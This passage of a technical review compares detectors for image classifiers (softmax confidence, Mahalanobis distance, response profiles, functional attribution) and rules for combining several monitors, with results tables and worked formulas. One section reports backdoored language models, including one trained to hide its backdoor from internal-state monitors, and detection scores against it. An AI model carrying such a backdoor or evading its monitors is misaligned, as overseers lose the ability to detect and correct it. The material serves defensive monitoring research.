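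The full detector adds two steps. It slightly changes each pixel in the direction that reduces the distance, which tends to separate normal from abnormal images more clearly. It also computes a distance d_ℓ at several depths in the network and merges the results:

s(x) = α_1 d_1(x) + α_2 d_2(x) + … + α_L d_L(x)

Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, learns the weights α from examples of good and bad inputs, so an input's score depends on which examples are used. Suppose an attacked image has a distance of 20 in an early layer and 2 in the last. If tuning on unfamiliar objects gave these layers weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the image would score 3.8. If tuning on attacks reversed the weights, it would score 18.2.

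For OOD detection, Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on 1,000 images from the same pair of normal and unfamiliar datasets they then tested it on. For adversarial detection, they tuned it on 10% of the test images and versions of them altered by the attack being tested. They report how much each step added for a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.

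| Score | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 55% |
| Distance with pixel adjustment | 92% |
| Distance with merged layers | 91% |
| Distance with both | 96% |

The distance alone, which needed no examples of the threat, detected just over half of the house numbers. The rest of the improvement came from steps that Lee and colleagues had tuned on house numbers.

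They also tried a fairer version, tuned only on normal images and on attacks by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel in a single step. For some datasets this made little difference. The detection rate for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, fell only from 99% to 98%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, however, it fell from 92% to 42%. The distance still did better than softmax confidence, which detected only 20%, but it missed more than half the unfamiliar images.

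Results on attacks were similar. After tuning on FGSM, the CIFAR-10 ResNet's detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that causes an error, compared with 0.96 after tuning on that attack. On DeepFool, which also looks for small changes, the AUROC was 0.78 after tuning on FGSM and 0.92 after tuning on DeepFool. The framework uses a single formula, but a detector with one set of weights for house numbers and another for DeepFool is two specialised monitors.

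The detector is now mainly of historical interest, although researchers still use its distance as a baseline. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) lists its results on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the distance has an AUROC of 0.59 on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data and 0.69 on less similar ones. Softmax confidence scores 0.80 and 0.78, so the 2018 ranking no longer holds on this benchmark. Later versions mostly keep the distance but change the features. One applies it to a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and another, Mahalanobis++, first scales all feature vectors to the same length.

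### Softmax confidence across causes of failure

Softmax confidence needs neither examples of a threat nor layer weights, so it meets the condition for a general monitor better than the tuned Mahalanobis detector does. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested how well it detects failures with different causes. Researchers in four fields had been developing confidence scores, each field with its own tests, although they all claimed to prevent unnoticed errors. Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from all four fields by testing whether each score could find the classifier's errors.

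The tests used six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The causes of failure were ordinary mistakes, 15 types of image corruption at five strengths, new classes, and unfamiliar varieties of known classes. In the last case, a network might learn the class "fish" from four kinds of fish and then be shown a fifth.

The tests used the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. Suppose a monitor ranks four predictions from most to least trustworthy, and only the third is wrong. Accepting the top one, two, three or four gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If the wrong prediction ranked last, the average would be 0.063. A more accurate classifier also lowers AURC, which matters because some monitoring methods change how the network trains.

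The table shows results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

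The figures for new classes are high partly because every prediction on a novel input is wrong. If half the test images are novel and the classifier gets all the others right, even a perfect monitor scores about 153. Scores are therefore comparable only within a row. The Mahalanobis distance was better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse everywhere else.

Across all the datasets, no method beat softmax confidence over the full range of failures. Either plain softmax or an average of 50 softmax outputs was best or close to best on everything except new classes. The 50 outputs come from running the network 50 times with random parts switched off. Averaging lowered the AURC of a convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 93 to 81, an improvement, but raised that of a vision transformer from 63 to 304 on tissue slides that differed from the training slides. The evidence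 therefore favours a family of similar scores, and an engineer would still have to choose between them.

Jaeger and colleagues also tested two scores, both calculated from the 50 runs, that should in theory respond to different causes. One measures how much the runs disagree, which should reveal new classes. The other measures how uncertain the runs are on average, which should reveal ambiguous images of known classes. The average-uncertainty score did better on ordinary images, as expected, but the disagreement score did not do better under shift. A signal that should in theory detect one threat may therefore make a poor specialised monitor for it.

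Even softmax confidence depends on careful implementation. Very confident predictions can round to exactly 1 in standard 32-bit arithmetic, so the monitor can't rank them. On CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, storing the values in 64 bits raised the AUROC for finding errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

The comparison did not include adversarial images, on which softmax confidence did worse than chance in Kalita and Singh's tests. The comparison therefore covers a range of natural causes of failure but not deliberate attacks.

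Other work mostly supports the finding on natural causes. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that no advanced score consistently beat softmax across its datasets, although the scores it tested detected some errors on every dataset. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compared confidence, feature distance and a combination of the two on CIFAR-10. The differences between softmax, a related entropy score and the combination were too small to interpret, and the experiment trained only one network. Distance-based methods did worse in that they could not certify a 5% risk target with 250 images.

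Kalita and Singh also cite a benchmark on medical images under shift in which no single score dominated. Softmax confidence is a strong default, but an engineer can't assume it will be the best choice for a particular system.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends the test beyond image classification to robot-control models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. One uncertainty score had the best average results when the positions or types of objects changed, and the second-best when the surroundings changed. Its average AUROC over 12 sets of tasks was 0.87, compared with 0.81 for a score that samples several possible actions. Novelty scores performed much less consistently, probably because a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene. The result supports a general monitor designed to detect failures,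 although the sampling score detected them earlier on average.

### One attack in training, others in use

Softmax confidence fails under attack, so a general monitor that also detects adversarial inputs needs other signals. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested whether a detector trained on one attack could recognise others.

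One detector works with models similar to CLIP, which measure how well an image matches a piece of text. It compares each image with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It then condenses the matches into 43 numbers that describe how strongly the image matches each category, how well related phrases agree, how far the response is from normal, and how stable the response is when the image is shifted slightly or blurred. A small network turns these numbers into one score.

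Combining several signals in one monitor improved detection. The category numbers and a few related statistics caught 74% of CIFAR-10 images attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The full set of signals caught 93%.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far then trained the detector on PGD and tested it on four other attacks, using three image collections and three models. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.998 in all 36 combinations. Detectors trained on the attack they would face scored higher in 35 of the 36, but by only 0.037 on average. The average gap was largest, at 0.068, for an attack that bends the image instead of changing pixel values directly, which is plausible because that attack differs most from PGD.

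The comparison gives the specialised detectors an advantage they would lack in use, because each is tested only on the attack it specialises in. A system that ran all of them on every image would accumulate false alarms from each, which could cancel a gain of 0.037. The experiment also omits the natural competitor, one detector trained on a mixture of attacks.

The detector is general only across adversarial attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test it on fog, new classes or ordinary mistakes, and they leave real-world shifts to future work. When the attacks were also designed to evade the detector, its average AUROC fell to 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10, another photograph collection. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.69 and 0.73 in the same test.

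### One method for backdoors and adversarial images

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested one method on an even wider range of threats. Their main target was backdoors, hidden rules that an attacker plants during training. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a faint pattern in an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

The method tests whether the network processes a new input the same way it processes inputs that engineers trust. It makes many small random changes to the network's weights and records each input's loss after every change. The loss measures how far the altered network departs from its original prediction. If two inputs rely on the same internal processes, their losses should rise and fall together. The basic score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs, and a low score is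 a warning.

Suppose a trusted image of a truck has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 after four changes. A normal truck image with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with those losses. An image with a trigger and losses of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0 with them.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this difference. A backdoor that damaged normal predictions would be easy to notice, so backdoors tend to use combinations of weights that hardly affect those predictions. Lyons Keenan and colleagues confirmed this in a toy network with about 12,500 weights, but caution that larger networks may behave differently.

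They evaluated the method on backdoored image classifiers with a measure called the defence effectiveness rating:

DER = (reduction in attack success − loss of normal accuracy + 1) / 2

Negative changes count as zero. A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5, and one that cuts attack success from 98% to 5% and normal accuracy from 93% to 90% has a DER of 0.95. The best version that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. For each detector that runs during use, Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest DER. This treats the detectors equally, but engineers could do the same only if they had examples of the backdoor.

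The method also worked on language models. One model gave a hostile reply whenever a user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The attribution method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.98, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55 and Mahalanobis++ scored 0.58. On another model, trained to hide its backdoor from monitors of its internal values, the three methods scored 1.00, 0.66 and 0.85, respectively.

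With the same settings, the method detected adversarial images from four attacks with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98. However, these figures come from a version that analyses a batch of test images together. This makes detection easier when the batch contains several abnormal images that resemble each other, but a car that must react to a single frame can't wait for a batch.

For unfamiliar images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues changed both the score and the settings. The new score measures changes in all the class probabilities instead of the loss for the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, the single-image version had an AUROC of 0.87 on unfamiliar images similar to the training images and 0.90 on less similar ones. Softmax confidence did slightly better on both. The same approach applies to three threats, but it is not yet one monitor with a single score and threshold for all of them.

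The method may also be poor at detecting ordinary mistakes. A network that mistakes a cat for a dog may be using its normal processes, in which case the image's losses would correlate with those of trusted images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues recommend using the method as part of an ensemble, in which a monitor that needs less compute first selects suspicious inputs.

### Limits on learning from normal data

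Some obstacles remain no matter how good the score is. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied learners trained only on labelled normal data. They asked when such a learner can come close to the best available detector as its training data grow, regardless of what share of its later inputs are OOD.

One of their impossibility results concerns normal and OOD inputs that overlap. Suppose blurred grey images make up 10% of normal inputs and 60% of OOD inputs. If 1% of all inputs are OOD, then 9.9% of all inputs are normal grey images and 0.6% are OOD grey images, so accepting grey images causes fewer errors than rejecting them. If half of all inputs are OOD, the figures are 5% and 30%, so rejecting them is better. The learner cannot determine which rule to choose from normal training images, however many it has, because they are identical in both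 cases.

Fang and colleagues also prove that OOD detection can be impossible to learn even when normal and OOD inputs don't overlap, if the OOD inputs can come from anywhere else and the learner's possible rules are of limited complexity. Their theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible threat, but they don't imply that every practical detector must fail, because learning is possible in some narrower settings that they identify.

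An ensemble has the same limit if all its members learn only from normal data. However many scores it combines, the result is one rule that accepts or rejects each input, with no more information about OOD inputs than a single monitor has. Examples of fog or an estimate of how often it occurs would help, but engineers could also give either to a general monitor. Specialised monitors make such knowledge easier to use, which helps only with threats that somebody has foreseen.

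### Limits of a classifier's own features

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier learns features that separate its known classes, but its training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck because the dog shares the features the network uses to identify trucks.

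Feature scores measure whether an input produces unusual features, and confidence scores measure whether the network is unsure which known class to choose. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether the input comes from a different source. An ordinary image can be ambiguous, and an unfamiliar one can produce normal features and high confidence.

Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from normal images with an AUROC of only 0.54. To find out whether a better score could help on larger networks, they trained a simple linear classifier on labelled features from both normal and unfamiliar images. Even this "oracle" could not clearly separate the two on the harder datasets. They call its remaining error irreducible, but a non-linear classifier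 might reduce it, so the figure is better treated as an estimate than a strict limit.

A second experiment is more favourable to specialised monitors. The Mahalanobis distance uses all the features, including many that do not help detect a given type of unfamiliar image. When Li and colleagues used examples of that type to keep only the most useful directions in the feature space, the AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But directions chosen for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on two others. Engineers who have examples of a threat can therefore gain a lot by building a monitor for it, but they may detect other threats less well if they use that monitor alone.

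The argument is weaker against a monitor that looks for wrong predictions. An OOD monitor makes a mistake if it rejects an ambiguous photograph of a cat, but a monitor for wrong predictions may be right to reject it if the network is likely to mislabel it, so uncertainty between known classes is useful information for that monitor. The dog that the network confidently labels as a cat remains a problem for both kinds of monitor.

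Combining scores does not help with that dog if all the scores use the same features. The logits are calculated from the last layer's features, so two images with identical features also have identical logits, softmax shares and Mahalanobis distances, and any ensemble of these scores must treat them alike. Li and colleagues report that hybrids of feature and logit scores, larger models and more training data do not remove the underlying problem.

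Members of an ensemble can avoid this limit by using information that the last layer has discarded. Earlier layers may still contain it, which is one argument for merging layers as Lee and colleagues did. A pixel monitor or a separately trained network may also have it, although Li and colleagues find that generative models have serious limitations. If the first network mistakes a dog for a cat, a second network that has learned to recognise dogs could catch the error, but another score computed from the first network's final features could not.

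## Combining several monitors into one decision

A system with several monitors that use different information still has to make one decision, whether to accept or reject a prediction. The rules for combining the monitors differ in how much engineers need to know about the threats. Some rules need only examples of safe inputs, meaning inputs the system should accept. Others also need examples of the threats. The best possible rule depends on how common each threat is.

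The right rule for combining monitors also depends on whether they are general or specialised. General monitors all check for signs of the same thing, so agreement between them strengthens the case for an alarm. Specialised monitors check for different things, so disagreement between them is little evidence against an alarm. On a foggy image, for example, only the fog monitor should react, not the monitors for attacks and new classes.

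### Counting alarms

The simplest rules count alarms. Let a_k(x) be 1 if monitor k raises an alarm on input x and 0 if it doesn't. A system with d monitors rejects the prediction if

a_1(x) + a_2(x) + … + a_d(x) ≥ m

Setting m to 1 gives the OR rule. Setting it to d gives the AND rule, under which every monitor has to raise an alarm, and setting it just above d/2 gives a majority vote. Engineers need only safe inputs to set up these rules, since they can choose each monitor's threshold by the share of safe inputs it rejects.

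Suppose a system has three monitors that err independently, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a specialised ensemble, each monitor catches 80% of the cases of its own threat and flags other threats no more often than safe inputs. In a general ensemble, each monitor catches 80% of the cases of every threat.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection rate, specialised members | Detection rate, general members |
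|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 14.3% | 82% | 99% |
| Majority | 0.7% | 8% | 90% |
| AND | 0.01% | 0.2% | 51% |

A majority vote among general monitors catches more threats and raises fewer false alarms than any one of them, but it would help less in practice than in the table because real monitors often make the same mistakes. Majority voting fails with specialised monitors because a foggy image, for example, normally sets off only one of the three. Only the OR rule, which raises an alarm when any monitor does, preserves the specialised monitors' ability to detect threats, but it also raises more false alarms.

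Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, tested an OR rule on monitors designed for different threats. They used tabular data instead of images, and each monitor judged a whole batch of rows at once. One monitor compares the values in each input column with earlier data, which suits it to detecting covariate shift. Another compares the classifier's output probabilities and is meant to detect changes in how common each class is. To limit false alarms, each monitor has a stricter threshold in the ensemble than it would alone.

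They applied ten kinds of artificial shift to 21 datasets. The table gives some of the detection rates for batches of 1,000 rows.

| Shift | Output monitor | Column monitor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the largest class removed | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Faint noise | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Adversarial changes | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Rows chosen for closeness to the smallest class | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

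The two monitors complement each other, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The ensemble's average accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the column monitor, but Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt tuned the ensemble's thresholds to each dataset and used standard thresholds for the single monitors. In another test, the same tuning made the single monitors more sensitive too. The accuracy measure also includes about ten shifted batches for every unshifted one, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would score about 0.91. The tuning aimed to hold false alarms at 5%, but exceeding that rate would barely change the accuracy.

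Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt made a closer comparison, using a monitor that trains a classifier to tell new rows from old ones. In one version, the classifier saw both the columns and the model's outputs. In another, it saw only the columns and was combined with the output monitor under the OR rule. Both versions had the same information and tuned thresholds. At 1,000 rows, the single classifier had an accuracy of 0.63 and the pair had 0.72. This is modest evidence for keeping the parts separate, because results varied widely between datasets and Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt describe the two versions as very similar. The study also dates from 2021 and used batches of tabular data, so its results may not apply to single images.

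### Blending scores

When a system counts alarms, it treats a score just above the threshold the same as an extreme one. Engineers can keep that information by blending the scores themselves. Because scores have different scales, they first compute the mean m_k and standard deviation σ_k of each score on safe inputs. They then average the normalised scores:

s(x) = (1/d) × [(s_1(x) − m_1)/σ_1 + … + (s_d(x) − m_d)/σ_d]

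Averaging the monitors' normalised scores also requires only safe inputs for calibration, but it dilutes a warning from a single specialised monitor. Suppose four monitors have independent scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on safe inputs. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.82 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the monitor for fog scores 3 on an image and the others score 0, the average is 0.75 and the system accepts the image. The fog monitor alone would reject it, because its threshold at the same false-alarm rate is 1.645.

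Averaging also fails when a threat moves two scores in opposite directions. Many attacked images make the classifier unusually confident, which makes the softmax confidence score less alarming than normal. If that score is two standard deviations less alarming and the feature drift score is two standard deviations more alarming, the two cancel out.

*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* multiplies several scores, including the energy score, ViM, and the distance from an image's features to the class averages. Multiplying the scores has the same effect as adding their logarithms. For some scores, it first rescales or clips the network's internal values to separate familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly. It also checks whether the logits and the nearest class average give the same label. With a vision transformer, they agreed on 90% of ImageNet images but on only 43%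 to 66% of images in four unfamiliar collections.

With ImageNet as the normal data, the ensemble's average AUROC over the four collections was 0.941 on a convolutional network, against 0.929 for the best single method, ASH-S. The results table lists identical figures throughout for two other methods, ReAct and VRA, on this network. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison may lack a strong competitor. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble scored 0.925 and the best single method 0.910.

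On the transformer, the ensemble barely beat VRA, by 0.943 to 0.942. VRA did better on three of the four collections but much worse on pictures of textures. The ensemble had no comparable weak spot, which is an advantage for engineers who don't know what unfamiliar images to expect.

The same work offers a mathematical argument for multiplying scores. It defines the separation V(S) as the average score on normal images minus the average on unfamiliar ones, with higher scores for normal images. If two scores vary together at least as strongly on normal images as on unfamiliar ones, then

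V(S_1 · S_2) ≥ max(V(S_1), V(S_2))

The proof also rescales the scores so that their averages on unfamiliar images are at least 1. But V is a poor measure of detection, because multiplying a score and its threshold by ten makes V ten times as large without changing any decision. The evidence for this ensemble therefore comes from the experiments.

Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, searched for good combinations among 28 general OOD scores. They tried four rules. One was a vote in which a tie counts as an alarm, so with two members it becomes the OR rule. Another computes

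F(x) = the share of safe images on which every score is no higher than it is on x

and raises an alarm if F(x) is above a threshold. A third rule fits a smooth statistical model, known as a copula, to the same quantity. The last measures how far out an image's scores lie in the cloud of scores from safe images.

F(x) can't be higher than the image's lowest percentile across the scores. If an image is in the 99.9th percentile on one score and the 50th on another, F(x) is at most 0.5. The rule therefore works much like a logical AND. That is reasonable for general detectors, but it would hide a warning that only one specialised detector gives.

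The table shows the AUROC of the best single score, of majority voting with members chosen by one of three search methods, and of the best pairing of rule and search method.

| Normal data | Unfamiliar images | Best single score | Majority vote | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar to normal | 0.907 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | Less similar | 0.933 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar to normal | 0.804 | 0.819 | 0.822 |
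| CIFAR-100 | Less similar | 0.866 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| ImageNet-200 | Similar to normal | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.883 |
| ImageNet-200 | Less similar | 0.930 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

The last column somewhat overstates performance because it shows the best of twelve results in each row. The majority vote is more convincing, since it is a simple rule and beat the best single score in all six tests. But even for the vote, Novello and colleagues chose which scores to include using half of the unfamiliar images from each benchmark, then tested them on the other half. Choosing what to combine therefore requires examples of the threat, although the combination rules require only safe inputs. When the researchers searched for combinations using other images as substitutes, many of those they found still offered better trade-offs than any single score.

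Combining more than four scores brought almost no further benefit and sometimes reduced the AUROC. Similarly, in *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adding one more logit or feature score to the ensemble either left the average almost unchanged or lowered it, in the worst case from 0.943 to 0.937.

The members in both works are general detectors, so these gains support blending signals in a general monitor, not building specialised ones.

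### The best rule when the mix of threats is known

An equal weighting is only a guess. The ideal weights follow from how common each kind of input is among safe inputs and under each threat. Let p_0(x) be the probability of input x among safe inputs and p_k(x) its probability under threat k. If threat k accounts for a share π_k of all bad inputs, the probability of x among bad inputs is

p_bad(x) = π_1 p_1(x) + π_2 p_2(x) + … + π_K p_K(x)

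A monitor that rejects x adds p_bad(x) to its detection rate and p_0(x) to its false-alarm rate. To get the most detection from a limited false-alarm rate, it should first reject the inputs with the highest ratio of p_bad(x) to p_0(x). Statisticians call this result the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The best monitor therefore rejects x if p_bad(x)/p_0(x) is above a threshold τ, or, written out in full, if

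π_1 Λ_1(x) + π_2 Λ_2(x) + … + π_K Λ_K(x) > τ, where Λ_k(x) = p_k(x)/p_0(x)

The likelihood ratio Λ_k(x) measures how many times more common an input x is under threat k than among safe inputs, and it is the ideal score for a monitor specialised in threat k. The ideal single monitor therefore takes a weighted sum of these specialised scores and applies one threshold to the total.

Suppose a camera produces three types of image: ordinary, hazy, and unstable. An image is unstable if slight blurring changes its predicted label. Fog and attacks are the only threats.

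| Type of image | Safe inputs | Fog | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Hazy | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Unstable | 5% | 5% | 70% |

For hazy images, the likelihood ratio is 55/5 = 11 for fog and 10/5 = 2 for attacks. For unstable images, it is 1 for fog and 14 for attacks. If 80% of bad inputs come from fog and the rest from attacks, the weighted sum of the ratios is 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 2 = 9.2 for hazy images and 3.6 for unstable ones. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, the monitor should therefore reject hazy images, which catches 46% of bad inputs. If only 20% of bad inputs come from fog, the sums are 3.8 and 11.4, so the monitor should reject unstable images instead.

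Engineers can also train a single classifier instead of building the parts separately. They train it on equal numbers of safe and bad inputs, with the threats in their true proportions. Ideally, its output is b(x) = p_bad(x)/[p_bad(x) + p_0(x)], so b(x)/[1 − b(x)] is the same ratio as before. Separate parts are easier to adapt, because engineers can raise the weight for fog in winter without retraining anything. Neither approach accounts for a threat that nobody foresaw, because such a threat has no term in the sum and no examples in the training data.

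The formula also explains why averages and products suit general monitors better than specialised ones. Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct when two scores are independent evidence about the same threat, but ratios for alternative threats should be added in proportion to the threats' shares. Suppose an image is 100 times as common under fog as among safe inputs, but only 0.01 times as common under attack. Multiplying the ratios gives 1, which suggests no evidence of danger, while adding them with equal shares gives about 50, which is strong evidence.

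The OR rule roughly approximates that sum. If each specialised monitor outputs its weighted ratio and all of them share one threshold, OR raises an alarm when the largest term exceeds that threshold. The sum is always between one and K times its largest term. The two rules differ mainly when there is moderate evidence for several threats at once.

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive a rule of the same form for rejecting both likely errors and OOD inputs. Let a be the cost of accepting a wrong prediction on an in-distribution input, b the cost of accepting an OOD input, and c the cost of rejecting an in-distribution input. Write P(y|x) for the probability that the true class is y, and p_in and p_out for the in-distribution and OOD probabilities of x. Accepting x has an expected cost of a × p_in(x)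 × [1 − max P(y|x)] + b × p_out(x), and rejecting it costs c × p_in(x). Dividing by p_in(x) shows that the system should reject x if

a × [1 − max P(y|x)] + b × p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c

The first term reflects the chance of an ordinary mistake and the second the chance that the input is unfamiliar. Suppose the costs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the most likely class has a probability of 0.87, and the input is a tenth as common among OOD inputs as among normal ones. The terms are then 0.078 and 0.03. An OR rule that rejects when either term exceeds 0.1 would accept the prediction. But their sum is 0.108, which is above 0.1, so the best decision is to reject it.

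In practice, engineers have to replace both terms with estimates. Krumpl and colleagues' figures suggest pairing softmax confidence, which was good at finding ordinary mistakes, with GRAM, which was good at finding unfamiliar images. But a softmax share of 0.87 doesn't guarantee that the network is right 87% of the time, and GRAM's score is not a likelihood ratio. The costs a and b are the correct weights only if engineers first convert the scores to the right scales.

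### Learning the weights from examples

Logistic regression avoids the need to calculate likelihood ratios. It estimates the probability that an input is bad directly from the monitors' scores:

b(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[w_0 + w_1 s_1(x) + … + w_d s_d(x)]))

Engineers fit the weights w on labelled examples of safe and bad inputs, so the weights reflect the mix of threats in those examples. If 90% of the bad examples are foggy, a monitor that detects only attacks is likely to get little weight, even if attacks later become common. Because the formula adds the scores before converting them into a probability, a low score from one monitor can also offset a high score from another, as in an average.

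Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, used this method to combine signals of two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is high when an input lies far from the training data. Aleatoric uncertainty is high when several known classes seem plausible. Kaur and colleagues began with an OR rule:

reject x if H(x) > δ_a or max over classes c of q_c(x) < δ_e

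Here H(x) = −[p(1) log p(1) + p(2) log p(2) + …] is the entropy of the predicted class shares, which is highest when all classes get equal shares. The function q_c(x) estimates how common inputs like x are in class c, and δ_a and δ_e are thresholds. They noted that a system could also use the larger of the two excesses over the thresholds or a weighted sum of the two measures. Their experiments used the weighted sum.

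Each of the paper's two detectors used logistic regression to combine one signal of each kind. The first used the Mahalanobis distance and ODIN. The second used the error from reconstructing an image's features from their principal components and a measure based on the nearest training images. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Distance and ODIN | Rebuilding and neighbours | All four signals |
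|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 32% | 53% | 77% | 66% | 83% |
| LSUN scenes | 45% | 78% | 80% | 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 45% | 68% | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Four CIFAR-100 classes | 38% | 38% | 48% | 50% | 51% |

The full ensemble far outperformed softmax confidence, but it beat the better of its two halves by only one to six percentage points. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the baselines date from 2016 to 2018. They are also not evidence for specialisation by threat, because the signals measure different kinds of uncertainty but were all used to detect unfamiliar images.

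Kaur and colleagues normally fitted the weights on a small sample of the unfamiliar images, but they also tried using attacked images instead. With these weights, the ensemble detected 86% of house numbers on another network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 73% for the Mahalanobis distance. On a network trained on house numbers, the distance alone did slightly better than the ensemble on all three unfamiliar collections. Weights learned from one threat can therefore be useful for another, but the ensemble may do worse than its best member.

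### When the mix is unknown

Engineers often have examples of each threat without knowing how common each will be in use, and an attacker may change the mix of threats on purpose. In the camera example, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm limit can reject hazy images and catch 55% of fog but only 10% of attacks. If it rejects unstable images instead, it catches 5% of fog and 70% of attacks. No rule within that limit catches both 55% of fog and 70% of attacks, so no single test is best for every threat.

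A minimax rule minimises the worst loss over all the threats. If L_k(w) is the loss on threat k with weights w, such as the share of those inputs that the monitor misses, engineers choose

w* = the weights that make the largest of L_1(w), …, L_K(w) as small as possible

Minimax monitors need examples of every threat but not the threats' frequencies. In the camera example, the minimax monitor rejects 59% of hazy images and 41% of unstable ones, chosen at random. This stays within the 5% limit and catches 34.5% of fog and 34.5% of attacks. The same monitor would also be optimal if fog made up about 55% of bad inputs, because hazy and unstable images would then have equal weighted sums. This is the least favourable mix of threats, and minimax amounts to preparing for it.

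Because of that caution, the minimax monitor catches 34.5% of bad inputs if fog makes up 80% of them, while a monitor designed for that mix would catch 46%. A threat that is nearly impossible to detect causes a more serious problem. Its loss is the largest whatever the monitor does, so minimising the worst loss can sacrifice detection of all the other threats for a tiny improvement on that one.

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, apply the idea to one image at a time. Detector k estimates the probability q_k(x) that image x is adversarial. The combined score is

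q*(x) = w_1 q_1(x) + … + w_K q_K(x)

For each image, the method calculates new weights that minimise the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence from any detector's estimate to the combined score. The divergence for each detector measures how much the system would lose by using the combined score if that detector were right. The method requires no examples beyond those used to train the detectors. It protects against disagreement between detectors, but not against an attack that they all miss.

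Because each detector supplies only one probability, the combined score depends only on the highest and lowest estimates. The divergence grows as an estimate moves away from q* in either direction, so the largest divergence belongs to one of these two extremes. The combined score is 0.5 whether four detectors give 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95 or 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, whereas the plain averages would be 0.275 and 0.725. A single specialised detector can therefore raise the score considerably, even when it is faulty.

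Granese and colleagues tested the method on a demanding task in which an attacker alters the same photograph in up to 13 ways and the system must detect every version that fools the classifier. The ensemble had four small networks that saw only the classifier's logits. Each was trained on PGD attacks with a different objective, so the networks were specialised, though only within adversarial inputs. The baseline was NSS, which detects disturbances in the statistical patterns of natural photographs and had been the strongest detector of its type in an earlier test of such combined attacks. The table gives some of the AUROCs on CIFAR-10.

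| Attacks on each photograph | NSS | Minimax ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.570 | 0.819 |
| 12 attacks, maximum pixel change 0.0625 | 0.960 | 0.920 |
| 13 attacks, maximum pixel change 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.889 |
| 12 attacks, maximum pixel change 0.25 | 0.973 | 0.959 |
| Small rotations and shifts | 0.885 | 0.827 |

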